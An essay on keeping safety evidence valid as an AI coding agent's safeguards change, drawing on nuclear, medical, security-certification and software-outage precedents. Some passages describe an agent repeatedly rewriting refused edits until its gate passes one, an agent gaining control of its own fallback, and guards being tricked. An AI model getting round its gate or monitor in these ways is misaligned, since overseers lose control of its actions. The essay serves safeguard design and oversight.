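Suppose, for example, that the old pfd was either 0.01 or 0.00001, with equal probability. If the new version has the same pfd as the old, passing 1,000 tests practically rules out 0.01 and leaves an expected pfd of about 0.00001. Now suppose instead that the change would have improved a bad version from 0.01 to 0.001 and left a good one unchanged. A version with a pfd of 0.001 has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the assessor can't rule it out. The expected pfd is then about 0.00028, some 27 times higher, even though the new version is at least as good in both cases, because the improvement makes a bad version harder to detect.

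The argument depends on c, but Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone had given it a value. Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have made things worse. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a related question, whether a method that has always worked will work again. After n successes in n attempts, someone who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a team needs 98 earlier changes, none of them harmful, to justify a c of 0.99.

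The design of a change can justify more confidence than a team's history can. Salako and colleagues consider a safety system to which engineers add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action. The new system fails only on demands that the old one would also have failed on, so its probability of failure on demand cannot be higher. Some doubt remains because the monitor might interfere with the old system.

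A long record for the old version can become a disadvantage. In one set of calculations by Salako and colleagues, with a required probability of failure on demand of one in 100 million, the old record stopped helping after about 500 million demands without a failure and then began to weaken the case for the new version. The better the old version looks, the more weight a cautious assessor has to give to the possibility that it was unusually reliable and its replacement is not.

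### When the agent chooses the demands

The main objection to applying these methods to AI is that they assume the demands on a system are independent and resemble the tests. That is reasonable for a reactor's shutdown system, because the way a pipe breaks doesn't depend on the software's weaknesses. But an AI agent writes the edits that its guard has to judge, and it may write unusual ones or keep writing the kind that get through.

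Suppose a gate has a pfd of 0.0001 on ordinary forbidden edits, but the agent has found one kind that always passes. If a share s of its forbidden edits are of that kind, the pfd becomes

(1 − s) × p + s × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s).

This has the same form as the bound for a replaced system, with s in place of the assessor's doubt. A share of 1% again gives 0.0101. But more tests on ordinary edits won't lower this figure, because they don't include the kind of edit that gets through.

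An agent that rewrites each refused edit until a version passes is searching for edits the gate wrongly accepts, even if it doesn't intend to.

Similar demands cause a different problem. Suppose the payment company builds 3,000 test edits by making 50 variants of each of 60 examples. If the gate always treats the variants of an example alike, the company has effectively run only 60 tests. By the 3/p rule, these support a pfd below 0.05, not below 0.001.

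A new agent can also change the demands on the guard even when the guard stays the same. Littlewood and colleagues believe that their results apply equally to one system moved between two environments, where c is the confidence that the new environment is no harder. They mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4 because they wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no more demanding. When the payment company gives its agent a new model, it moves the gate and the monitor to a new environment. Even if the company is 99% confident that the new agent's edits are no harder to judge, the bound increases by the same factor of a hundred until the company has tested the safeguard on those edits.

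Some claims do not depend on which demands arrive. A proof that the gate never permits what the policy file forbids covers every edit, including one designed to defeat the gate. Similarly, if the new version fails only on demands that the old one also failed on, it is no worse for any mixture of demands, although this comparison does not show how good either version is.

Test results can still support a narrower claim, such as "The monitor missed 20% of the harmful edits that this agent produced in October."

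Salako and colleagues also describe stress tests, in which engineers include more of the difficult kinds of demand than the system will meet in use. Such tests give a cautious estimate if the demands within each kind are typical. That condition fails when an agent can pick the worst example of each kind.

### A revised policy file

Suppose the payments team proposes three edits to its 300-line policy file. The edits remove two network destinations the agent no longer needs, replace 40 file rules with six patterns meant to have the same effect, and let the agent change refund code for the first time.

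If the company had a proof that the gate enforces any valid policy file, that proof would still hold after all three edits, but it would not show that the new policy forbids the right things. seL4 separates mechanism from policy in a similar way. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain that its mechanisms need verifying only once, while each owner sets the policy, subject to conditions that the proof software can check.

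With the two destinations removed, the new file permits less than the old one, so it cannot let through anything the old one stopped, whatever the agent sends. The engineers only have to check that no legitimate work and no part of the fallback needs either destination.

The engineers can list every file in the repository and confirm that the old rules and the six new patterns treat each one the same way. The remaining risk is that, for files that don't exist yet, a broad pattern might permit something the old rules would have refused.

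Suppose the team has made 98 similar rewrites, none of which made the policy worse, so c is 0.99. Suppose also that the old file stopped all of 30,000 forbidden edits in an earlier test, which supports a pfd below 0.0001 with 95% confidence. The simple bound treats the old pfd as known. If the assessor reads that result as a 5% doubt about the old pfd, the formula from Littlewood and colleagues becomes 1 − (0.99 − 0.05)(1 − 0.0001), or about 0.06. New tests reduce the bound as follows:

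| New tests passed | Bound if the old pfd is known to be 0.0001 | Bound if the assessor is only 95% sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.00014 | 0.00033 |
| 1,000 | 0.000104 | 0.00012 |

A hundred new tests are therefore very useful here, though without the old record they would support only a pfd below 0.03 at 95% confidence. The engineers should also rerun the 30,000 saved edits, which takes less than an hour. But if the person who wrote the patterns adjusted them until the saved edits passed, those edits no longer count as independent tests. Someone who did not write the patterns should write the new tests, and should include files with new names. The figures apply only to forbidden edits like those in the tests, so we can infer little from them about an agent that looks for a gap in the patterns.

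None of the calculation applies to the refund code edit. The old file refused every change to refund code, so its record contains no evidence about which changes are safe to permit. "No worse than before" is also the wrong standard, because the team is deliberately allowing something the old file forbade. The company has to decide which refund edits should still be refused, then test from scratch that they are, with about 3,000 tests for a pfd of 0.001. It also has to test the monitor on refund edits, because the gate always refused them and the monitor may never have judged one.

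## Deciding which changes need fresh approval

The payment company put real effort into working out how much its old evidence was still worth after only three edits to its policy file. Engineers who look after a safeguard change something almost every week, from renewing a key to retraining a monitor. Requiring a full review for every change would delay urgent fixes, but engineers who decide case by case will be tempted to skip the review whenever a deadline is close. Regulators in several fields have written tests for deciding in advance which changes need a full review.

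### The US nuclear rule

The operator of an American nuclear power station holds a licence that rests on a long safety analysis report. Since 1962, a rule called 10 CFR 50.59 has let operators make some changes to the plant without first asking the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The current text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, has eight criteria. The operator needs approval in advance if a change would do any of the following:

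- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either (four criteria)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material
- depart from the method of analysis that the safety report used

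A change to the technical specifications in the licence always needs approval. For other changes, the operator applies the test itself, keeps a written evaluation, and sends the regulator a summary at least every two years.

The test decides who has to review a change, not whether the change is safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which explains the present criteria, dropped the older term "unreviewed safety question" because it had led people to confuse the two. It also relaxed the standard. Operators had previously needed approval if the probability of an accident "may be increased" at all, which created a lot of work with no clear benefit to safety.

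The Commission counts an increase in an accident's calculated radiation dose as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the margin that remains below the legal limit. Suppose an accident would give control room staff a dose of 4 rem, and the limit is 5 rem. A change that raises the dose to 4.5 rem needs approval, because 10% of the remaining margin is only 0.1 rem. Now suppose a fuel-handling accident would give someone at the site boundary a thyroid dose of 50 rem, and the limit is 300 rem. The operator may make a change that raises it to 70 rem without approval, because 10% of the margin is 25 rem. The new dose must also stay within a stricter guideline for that type of accident, in this case 75 rem.

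The rule is valuable largely because of what it counts as a change. Even if the safety report describes a pump without mentioning its bearings, the operator must evaluate new bearings that could affect how the pump performs. Taking a component out of service for maintenance isn't a change, but the Commission saw no difference between leaving it out for a long time and removing it.

A new method of analysis also needs fresh approval. Otherwise an operator could adopt a more lenient method and later use it to show that a physical change passes. The payment company could do the same by accident if it replaced its monitor's test edits with easier ones in March and retrained the monitor in April.

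The Nuclear Energy Institute's industry guide, *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024), describes a change that involves no equipment. A plant moves from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so staff make their mid-shift rounds every six hours instead of every four. The safety analysis assumed that someone would find a broken steam or water pipe within four hours, so the new rota needs an evaluation, even though whoever drew it up may not know of that assumption. Similarly, if the payment company's managers began checking held edits twice a day instead of hourly, the gate's code would stay the same, but a customer data leak could last much longer while its fix waited for approval.

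Software changes caused enough trouble under the rule to need separate guidance. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) says that replacing one digital device with another is not automatically a like-for-like swap, since the new device may respond at a different speed or fail in a different way. Most digital changes to redundant safety systems need an evaluation, because one software fault could disable every copy.

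Under the same guidance, using different software in each channel removes that concern. This is hard to reconcile with the shared failures that Knight and Leveson found in separately written programs.

### Putting numbers on "minimal"

In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed a second way to meet the first two criteria, on accident frequency and equipment malfunctions. An operator could use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of many equipment failures and human errors into a yearly risk for the whole plant. This option would leave the other six criteria as they are, but a separate part of the proposal would loosen the one on methods of analysis. The commission's slides for an August public meeting, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), gave December 2026 as the expected date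 of the final rule.

Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the regulator's expert advisers, sets out the limits:

| | Most that one change may add, per reactor per year | Most the whole plant may reach, per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of damage to the reactor core | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
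| Frequency of a large early release of radiation | 5 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The second limit is more interesting to anyone designing a rule from scratch, because it applies to the sum of all changes. But it is loose, since a plant that starts at half the permitted core damage frequency could make about 100 changes of the largest permitted size before reaching the limit.

The operator must also maintain safety margins and "defence in depth", meaning several independent layers of protection. The advisers complained that operators following the draft guidance must document how they have done this but get little help in judging whether they have succeeded. They recommended that inspectors look closely at the first changes operators approve for themselves. The regulator has also asked the public whether the method works for plants with digital systems, the case closest to an AI safeguard.

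Some new reactor designs already have an alternative. The Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, announced in June that the regulator had endorsed the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2024 method for plants whose original licence relied heavily on risk assessment. Operators need an exemption from the ordinary rule to use it. Several of the method's nine criteria set thresholds. For example, a change needs approval if it would take the plant's total risk over a target, or turn an event that did not matter much to overall risk into one that does. Under these criteria, a tiny change that crosses a threshold needs approval, even though a much larger one that does not cross it may not.

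No one who runs an AI agent, including the payment company, has a model that could detect a change in risk of 5 in 10 million. The company can still borrow the structure of one limit for each change and another for the total.

### Security products, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying security products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory evaluates one exact version of the product, and a national body certifies it. When the developer changes the product, it writes an impact analysis that covers every difference from the certified version. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the body extends the certificate to the new version. If it is major, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again. A change is minor if it has little effect on the original assurance, even if it alters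 many lines of code, but the certification body can treat a collection of minor changes as major.

When a certificate is extended, the certification body has considered what the developer changed. Buyers often overlook that nobody has tested the product against attacks discovered since the original evaluation.

Medical devices that use machine learning pose a harder problem, because manufacturers expect to retrain them. In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, Congress has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their risks and benefits. For instance, a manufacturer might plan to retrain an image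 classifier on pictures from a new scanner and release the result only if it still finds a stated share of tumours. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission, though other changes may.

The nuclear regulator wants to do something similar for computer models used in safety analysis. It would approve an operator's process for checking its models, so that the operator could update them without seeking approval each time. Both schemes depend on somebody deciding in advance what counts as a failed update. That suits retraining a monitor, since the company can set a minimum catch rate and a maximum false alarm rate, but it doesn't suit a change that nobody foresaw.

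The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification" after it has gone on the market or into service. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider defined and documented at the start don't count.

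If another company makes the substantial modification, that company takes on the provider's duties. The payment company's coding agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act, but the same model would be if it were used to sort job applications. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026, so companies need to check which date applies to them.

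| Rule | Who applies the test first | Fresh approval is necessary if | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Plant operator | The change meets any of eight criteria | The plant as it now stands |
| Proposed US nuclear alternative | Plant operator | The change adds too much risk, or the total is too high | The plant as it now stands, plus a fixed ceiling |
| Common Criteria | Certification body, from the developer's analysis | The effect on assurance is major | The certified version |
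| FDA change plan | Manufacturer | The change departs from the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Limits in the approved plan |
| EU AI Act | Provider | The change was unforeseen and affects compliance or purpose | The original assessment |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission insisted that operators judge a change against the existing plant rather than the plant as first licensed. This makes sense because an analysis of a plant that no longer exists would be inaccurate, but it also means that every approved change moves the starting point for the next one.

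### How small steps add up

The 10% rule shows how far this can go. Take an accident with a calculated dose of 25 rem, a limit of 300, and no stricter guideline. The first change may raise the dose to 52.5. The remaining margin is now 247.5 rem, so the next change may add another 24.75. If each of n changes uses its full allowance, the dose becomes

300 − 275 × 0.9ⁿ.

After ten changes the dose is 204 rem, and after twenty it is 267. Each increase was no more than minimal and the dose never passes the limit, but the plant has only about 12% of its original margin left, and nobody outside the company has had to approve the changes. The Commission's lower guidelines stop the process early for some accidents. Without such a ceiling, the test for a single change puts no useful limit on the total increase.

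Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when people keep relying on an approval after the thing approved has changed. MCAS was a flight-control function that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle properly in sharp, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never fly. The first design acted only when the g-force was high and a sensor also gave a high reading for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

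In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. An aircraft close to stalling at low speed does not experience high g-forces, so Boeing removed the requirement for them before MCAS could activate. It also raised the limit on stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. Together, these changes meant that one faulty angle sensor could make MCAS push the nose down about four times as far as before, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

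Much of the safety case still described the earlier function. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave the limit as 0.6 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the revision, although the agency's test pilots did. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would cope with unwanted MCAS movements, but had not simulated the faulty sensor reading that could cause them or the other alarms that reading would set off. An international panel of regulators reported that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents.

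The increase in authority was too large to call a small step. Anyone who had compared the final MCAS with the version in the original safety analysis would have seen that it had four times the authority and half as many conditions for its use.

### Comparing with two earlier versions

The remedy is to compare each new version both with its predecessor and with the last version that somebody fully verified. Suppose the payment company measures the share of harmful edits that its monitor misses. Let m₀ be that share for the last fully verified monitor, mₙ₋₁ for the current one and mₙ for the proposed one. The company accepts the new monitor only if

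mₙ − mₙ₋₁ ≤ ε and mₙ − m₀ ≤ δ,

where ε is the most that one change may add and δ is the most that all changes since the full verification may add. With the first condition alone, n changes can add up to nε. If ε is one percentage point and the company retrains the monitor every month, the miss rate can go from 20% to 32% in a year, with an approval at every step. If δ is three points, the fourth one-point increase fails.

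Comparing with the older, verified version also makes slow decline easier to detect. Suppose the company tests each monitor on 1,000 fresh harmful edits. With a miss rate near 20%, the results for two equally good monitors will typically differ by nearly two points through luck, so a one-point decline would not stand out. After ten of these declines, the difference from the verified version is ten points, more than five times the typical variation. Running both monitors on the same edits reduces the effect of luck and prevents a change in the test from being mistaken for a change in the monitor. For the same reason, the nuclear regulator's staff advised operators in 1997 to use the same method to analyse the plant before and after a change.

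The company still needs to compare each version with its predecessor. Suppose its engineers improve the monitor until it misses only 10% of harmful edits, and the next version misses 20% again. That version matches the verified one, but it misses twice as many harmful edits as its predecessor. Some nuclear operators objected to the same comparison in the 10% rule, because an operator that makes a plant safer can then need permission to return to the earlier level of safety. A company may accept such a return, but someone should have to make that decision.

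Numerical measures don't reveal when changes become dangerous in combination. Suppose engineers let the agent write to a folder of log files in May so that it can diagnose faults, then move the fallback's settings into the same folder in September. Reviewers correctly find each change harmless by itself, because the folder contains nothing important in May and the settings stay the same in September. A reviewer will notice that the agent now controls its own fallback only by reading all the changes since the last full verification together and checking the inventory's list of who can alter what.

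Reviewing changes together can also hide a harmful one. The Commission worried that an operator's joint evaluation could pass a package in which an improvement in one place cancelled out a deterioration in another. The Nuclear Energy Institute's 2024 guide therefore allows joint evaluation only for changes that belong together, such as a bigger pump and the extra cooling it needs. The payment company should judge each change separately before it judges the total.

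All of this fails if the company treats each newly approved version as the verified version, m₀. m₀ should change only after a full verification, and the engineers have to keep the old version runnable.

### Why a safeguard ages when nobody touches it

Even if a company freezes the safeguard to avoid these decisions, the evidence for it still goes out of date, most obviously because the company upgrades the system it guards. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capability, more than to the safeguards or alignment training. It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

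An approval that relies mainly on a model being unable to do much harm loses its basis when a more capable model replaces it, even if every monitor and rule around it stays the same. An approver should therefore record which facts about the guarded system an approval relies on. For example, an approval might rely on the agent being unable to find flaws in the gate's libraries, which may no longer be true of next year's model.

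The agent's tools and tasks change as well. New tools can create ways around the guard, as the payment company's scheduler did, and a team may start using the agent for different jobs even if its tools stay the same. A monitor trained on two years of bug fixes has had few examples of database migrations to learn from. Outside attackers also learn, so an extended Common Criteria certificate becomes less informative each year.

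Because nobody uses the fallback until the guard triggers it, it can break without anyone noticing. The payment company's script needs a valid key, a copy of the last approved build, and a database that this build can still read. The key may expire, someone may delete old builds to save space, or a routine update may change the database format. The supplier may also withdraw the older model that takes over unfinished work. Under the Commission's view of components that stay out of service, a fallback that has been broken for months counts as removed without approval.

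Engineers who maintain emergency valves and shutdown systems deal with hidden failures through proof tests, regular tests whose purpose is to reveal them. Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and a test every T years finds and repairs any that exist. At a time t after a test, the chance that the device has already failed is 1 − exp(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises steadily from 0 to λT between tests, so its average is

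average pfd ≈ λT / 2.

If a device averages 0.02 failures a year, testing it yearly gives an average probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01. Testing the same device monthly lowers the average to about 0.0008.

A software fallback in a company that changes its systems every day may fail far more often. Suppose two of the payment company's last 24 monthly drills found the fallback broken. That suggests about one hidden failure a year, which with monthly drills gives an average pfd of 1/24, or about 0.04. Weekly drills would lower it to about 0.01 and daily drills to about 0.0014. Two failures are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show that a monthly drill can't support a claimed pfd of 0.001.

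The formula assumes that each test finds every failure. If a drill misses a tenth of them, those failures accumulate until someone runs a more thorough test. If the device with 0.02 failures a year gets a thorough test only once every ten years, the missed failures add 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.01 to the average, which cancels nearly all the benefit of monthly testing. A drill has this defect if it restores a build on a spare server but never checks whether the live service's keys stop working.

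Drills should happen after changes as well as on a regular schedule. If most hidden failures come from updates to the database or the credential service, a drill right after each update will find them sooner than a monthly drill.

### What AI developers have committed to

The large AI developers' published safety frameworks consider changes mostly in relation to the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) covers new models and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if those changes mean that the existing report on its safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) provides for updating a model's safety case after release if monitoring shows that this is necessary. Both companies and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to update a model's safety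 report when something materially undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include further training and access to new tools.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of two Claude models also applied to future models within a stated scope. This resembles an FDA change plan, and the value of both depends on how precisely the developer defines the scope.

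Outside reviewers also have to decide which changes call for a new review. METR (2026) reviewed the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 separately, and committed to publishing an updated review if the final public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. METR's verdict therefore applies to one version of the report, much as a Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product.

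The frameworks use words such as "significant" and "materially", which leave the decision to the developer's judgment. They have no limit comparable to the nuclear rule's 10% of remaining margin or its proposed ceiling on total risk. A developer could lower a monitor's sensitivity slightly each month without any single change seeming significant.

### Three classes of change

The payment company needs something it can apply in a few minutes. The scheme here is a synthesis of the rules above, and no regulator has adopted it. Reviewers work through it from the most serious class down:

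1. **Treat as new** if the change gives any trusted part a new power, lets the agent do something it could not do before, alters the safety claim or the way the company tests it, or replaces the agent. Old measurements don't count unless someone shows why they still apply.
2. **Re-verify** if the change could alter any decision the safeguard makes, or how long it takes. The company repeats the affected tests and compares the results with both earlier versions.
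3. **Routine** if the engineers can show that the safeguard will decide everything as before or will only refuse more, and that the fallback still works. They record the change and go ahead.

When reviewers can't agree on a class, the more serious one applies. The person who proposes a change should not classify it, and the agent should never do so.

| Proposed change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
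| Renew the fallback's access key with the same permissions | Routine | Nothing the safeguard decides will change, but a drill must follow, because a mistake would stay hidden |
| Remove two network destinations from the policy file | Routine | The gate can only refuse more, once the engineers have checked that the fallback needs neither destination |
| Install a new version of a library that the gate uses | Re-verify | The gate's own code is the same, but code it depends on is not |
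| Raise the monitor's refusal threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 | Re-verify | The gate will let through edits it used to hold |
| Retrain the monitor under a plan approved in advance | Re-verify | The plan fixes the tests and limits, but every score may change |
| Give the coding agent a new model | Treat as new | The monitor has never judged this agent's edits |
| Let edits with very low risk scores skip the managers' review | Treat as new | The monitor gains the power to grant permission |
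| Let the fallback restore the database as well as the software | Treat as new | The fallback gains the power to destroy payment records |

Ranking the changes by number of altered lines would have produced a different order. The threshold change is a single character, while the new library may contain thousands of altered lines, yet both belong to the same class. The threshold change is much quicker to re-verify, though, because the monitor's scores for the saved test edits have not changed, and the engineers can work out the new miss rate from them in minutes.

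When the company treats an agent as new, any proof about the gate still covers it, but the company has to measure the monitor's miss rate again.

Retraining is probably the hardest case in the table. If the company puts it in the top class, its engineers will retrain less often, and the monitor will fall behind the agent. But if the plan allows too much change, the company will have approved a year of drift in a single meeting. The middle class is defensible because there is a limit on total change since the last full verification. The plan should also expire on a fixed date, or sooner if the agent gets a new model.

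Routine changes need a limit as well. Each goes on the list of differences since the last full verification, and somebody reads the whole list regularly, perhaps every three months. The company should also reverify the entire safeguard at least once a year, even if the list is short, because of everything that has changed around it.

### Checking that the approved version is the one running

An approval applies to a particular version, which may not be the version in use. Nuclear regulators call it a de facto change when an inspector finds that a plant differs from its description and nobody evaluated the difference. At the payment company, an engineer might lower the threshold during an incident and forget to restore it. The unverified update channel could also replace an approved version without any engineer noticing.

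A cryptographic hash catches most of this. It is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. When the company approves a version, it records the hashes of the gate, policy file, monitor weights, monitor prompt and fallback script. A separate program recomputes them every few minutes on the live machines and raises an alarm if one differs. The company must keep the list of approved hashes where neither the agent nor the update channel can write to it.

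This works as long as people trust the machine that reports the hashes. A customer or regulator has only the company's word. *Proof-of-Guardrail* (March 2026) describes a way to give them better evidence. The developer runs the agent and an open-source guard inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it has loaded. The user receives this statement with the agent's answer and checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the code matches the published guard. The developer doesn't have to reveal the agent itself.

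The signature proves only that a particular guard ran, and that guard may be poor at its job. According to the paper, a dishonest developer could also build an agent that tricks the guard into approving bad answers, then show users a valid proof that the guard had checked them. Users have to trust the hardware maker too, and researchers have broken protected environments of this kind before.

The proof covers only what the processor measured. If the payment company's signed statement included the gate's code but left out the policy file, somebody could change the threshold from 0.8 to 1 and the signature would still be valid. A monitor that runs on an outside supplier's servers is harder to cover, because the company can't measure weights it never holds, and the supplier may update them without notice. The company can ask for a fixed model version in the contract. It can also send the monitor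 the same few hundred test edits every day and compare the scores with those from the day of approval. This would reveal many substitutions, but it wouldn't show whether the monitor still scores other edits the same way.

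## Repairing a safeguard while it is in use

Sometimes the approved version of a safeguard is already running when someone finds a gap in it. Suppose the payment company's engineers discover that their monitor never flags an error message that prints a customer's name. Fully verifying a new monitor takes three weeks. The agent proposes about 1,000 edits a day, and until someone closes the gap, any of them could add such a message without being flagged.

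Runtime repair means changing a safeguard while it is protecting a live system. Cloudflare, which filters traffic on its way to customers' websites, relies on it heavily. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how the company rushed out a rule in May 2019 to protect against attacks on a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. Attempts to exploit the flaw rose sharply soon after it became public, so a slower release would have left customers exposed during that rise.

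But anything that can repair a safeguard can also disable it. Live repair therefore adds to the trusted computing base (TCB): the channel that delivers the repair, the program or person that decides what to change, the check that accepts the result, and everyone who can start a repair. The payment company's inventory already includes the first of these, an unverified update channel that eight engineers can alter.

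The 2017 TRITON attack shows why the ability to repair a safeguard should normally be switched off. According to the FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, attackers used the TRITON malware against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and August of that year. These controllers shut the plant down in an emergency. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that their physical key switch was in "program mode", which permits reprogramming, at the time of the attack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to display an alarm whenever the switch is in that position, and to remove the key and keep it secure.

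Five years earlier, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) had argued in *S3A* that updates posed little danger to safety-critical systems, because trusted engineers made them rarely and never remotely. That argument depends on the switch staying locked between updates. The payment company can't send an engineer with a key for every repair, but it can replace the eight engineers' permanent access with one-hour access that two people must request together and that shows as an alarm while open.

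### Rules, code, retraining and automatic repair

A live repair can take several forms, which bring different things into the TCB:

| Repair | Example at the payment company | What people newly have to trust | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data or rules | A line in the policy file | Existing code, when it meets data it has never handled | Restore the old file |
| New code | A correction to the gate | The correction and the tools that build it | Reinstall the old build |
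| Retrained monitor | New weights | Training examples, labels and tests | Reload the old weights |
| Automatic repair | A program that writes and installs a rule after an incident | The failure detector, the repair program and the acceptance check | Automatic rollback that works without the repair program |

Some of the largest software outages of recent years began with changes of the first kind, which engineers often treat as the safest because the program stays the same.

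### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors customers' computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the machine. The company released new code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It sent new detection patterns, called Rapid Response Content, without those stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes this content as configuration data, not code.

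At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, a content update began crashing Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a template released in February. The template defined 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. This did no harm as long as every pattern accepted any value in the last field, because the software then didn't read that field. All the patterns in the automated tests accepted any value there, and so did the four that CrowdStrike released in March and April.

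One of the July patterns was the first to require a particular value in field 21. The program that checked new content also expected 21 values, so it approved the pattern. When the software on customers' machines tried to read the missing 21st value, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was under 1% of Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services. It took until July 29 to bring about 99% of CrowdStrike's sensors back online.

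CrowdStrike had relied on a stress test from March, the content checker, and four earlier successful releases. Four successes would be weak evidence even if all releases were alike, because the formula from Littlewood and Strigini would then give the next release a 5 in 6 chance of success. The four releases provided no evidence about field 21, because none had used it. CrowdStrike has since made its software check the length of the list before reading it, added tests that use every field, and begun releasing content in stages.

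### Three outages at Cloudflare

On July 2, 2019, a Cloudflare engineer released a firewall rule in a mode that recorded suspicious requests without blocking any. The rule still had to run, and its search pattern could make a computer try an enormous number of ways to match the same text. Running it used up the processors that handled web traffic around the world, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. The outage lasted 27 minutes.

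Cloudflare let firewall rules skip staged release so that it could respond quickly to new threats, and they normally reached every machine within about two seconds. This rule was not urgent. The tests checked that the firewall blocked the right requests, but not how much processor time it used. Weeks earlier, while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use, engineers had mistakenly removed a protection against runaway patterns.

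The rule was harder to stop than to release. At 14:02 engineers proposed switching off the firewall worldwide, but they couldn't log in to the control panel because the login service ran on the failing network. Some had also lost access because they used the panel too rarely. The engineers got in through a bypass that few had practised and switched off the firewall at 14:07. A small improvement to one defence therefore left customers without the firewall for 45 minutes, although Cloudflare's other protections kept working.

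In November 2025, a safeguard that updated itself caused a failure at Cloudflare. The company's bot detector is a learned model that scores how likely each web request is to be automated. It relies on a file listing the request features to consider, which a database query regenerates every five minutes. On November 18, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The detector normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit and crashed the software that carried customers' traffic.

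An older version of that software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away many real visitors. The fault was hard to diagnose because only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected an attack at first. Engineers then stopped the updates and restored an earlier file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began.

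A file that changes every five minutes changes 288 times a day, too often for a person to approve each version, so the acceptance check has to replace human approval. Even a simple comparison with the previous file would have flagged one that had doubled in size.

The next outage came less than three weeks later, on December 5. As Cloudflare (2025) describes, the company was protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It had to let its firewall inspect larger requests, and it released this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a different system, which sent the change to every server within seconds.

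Cloudflare used a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. The killswitch had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. It skipped the rule correctly, but the code contained a years-old bug. Later code tried to read the skipped rule's results, which did not exist, and failed. For 25 minutes, websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors.

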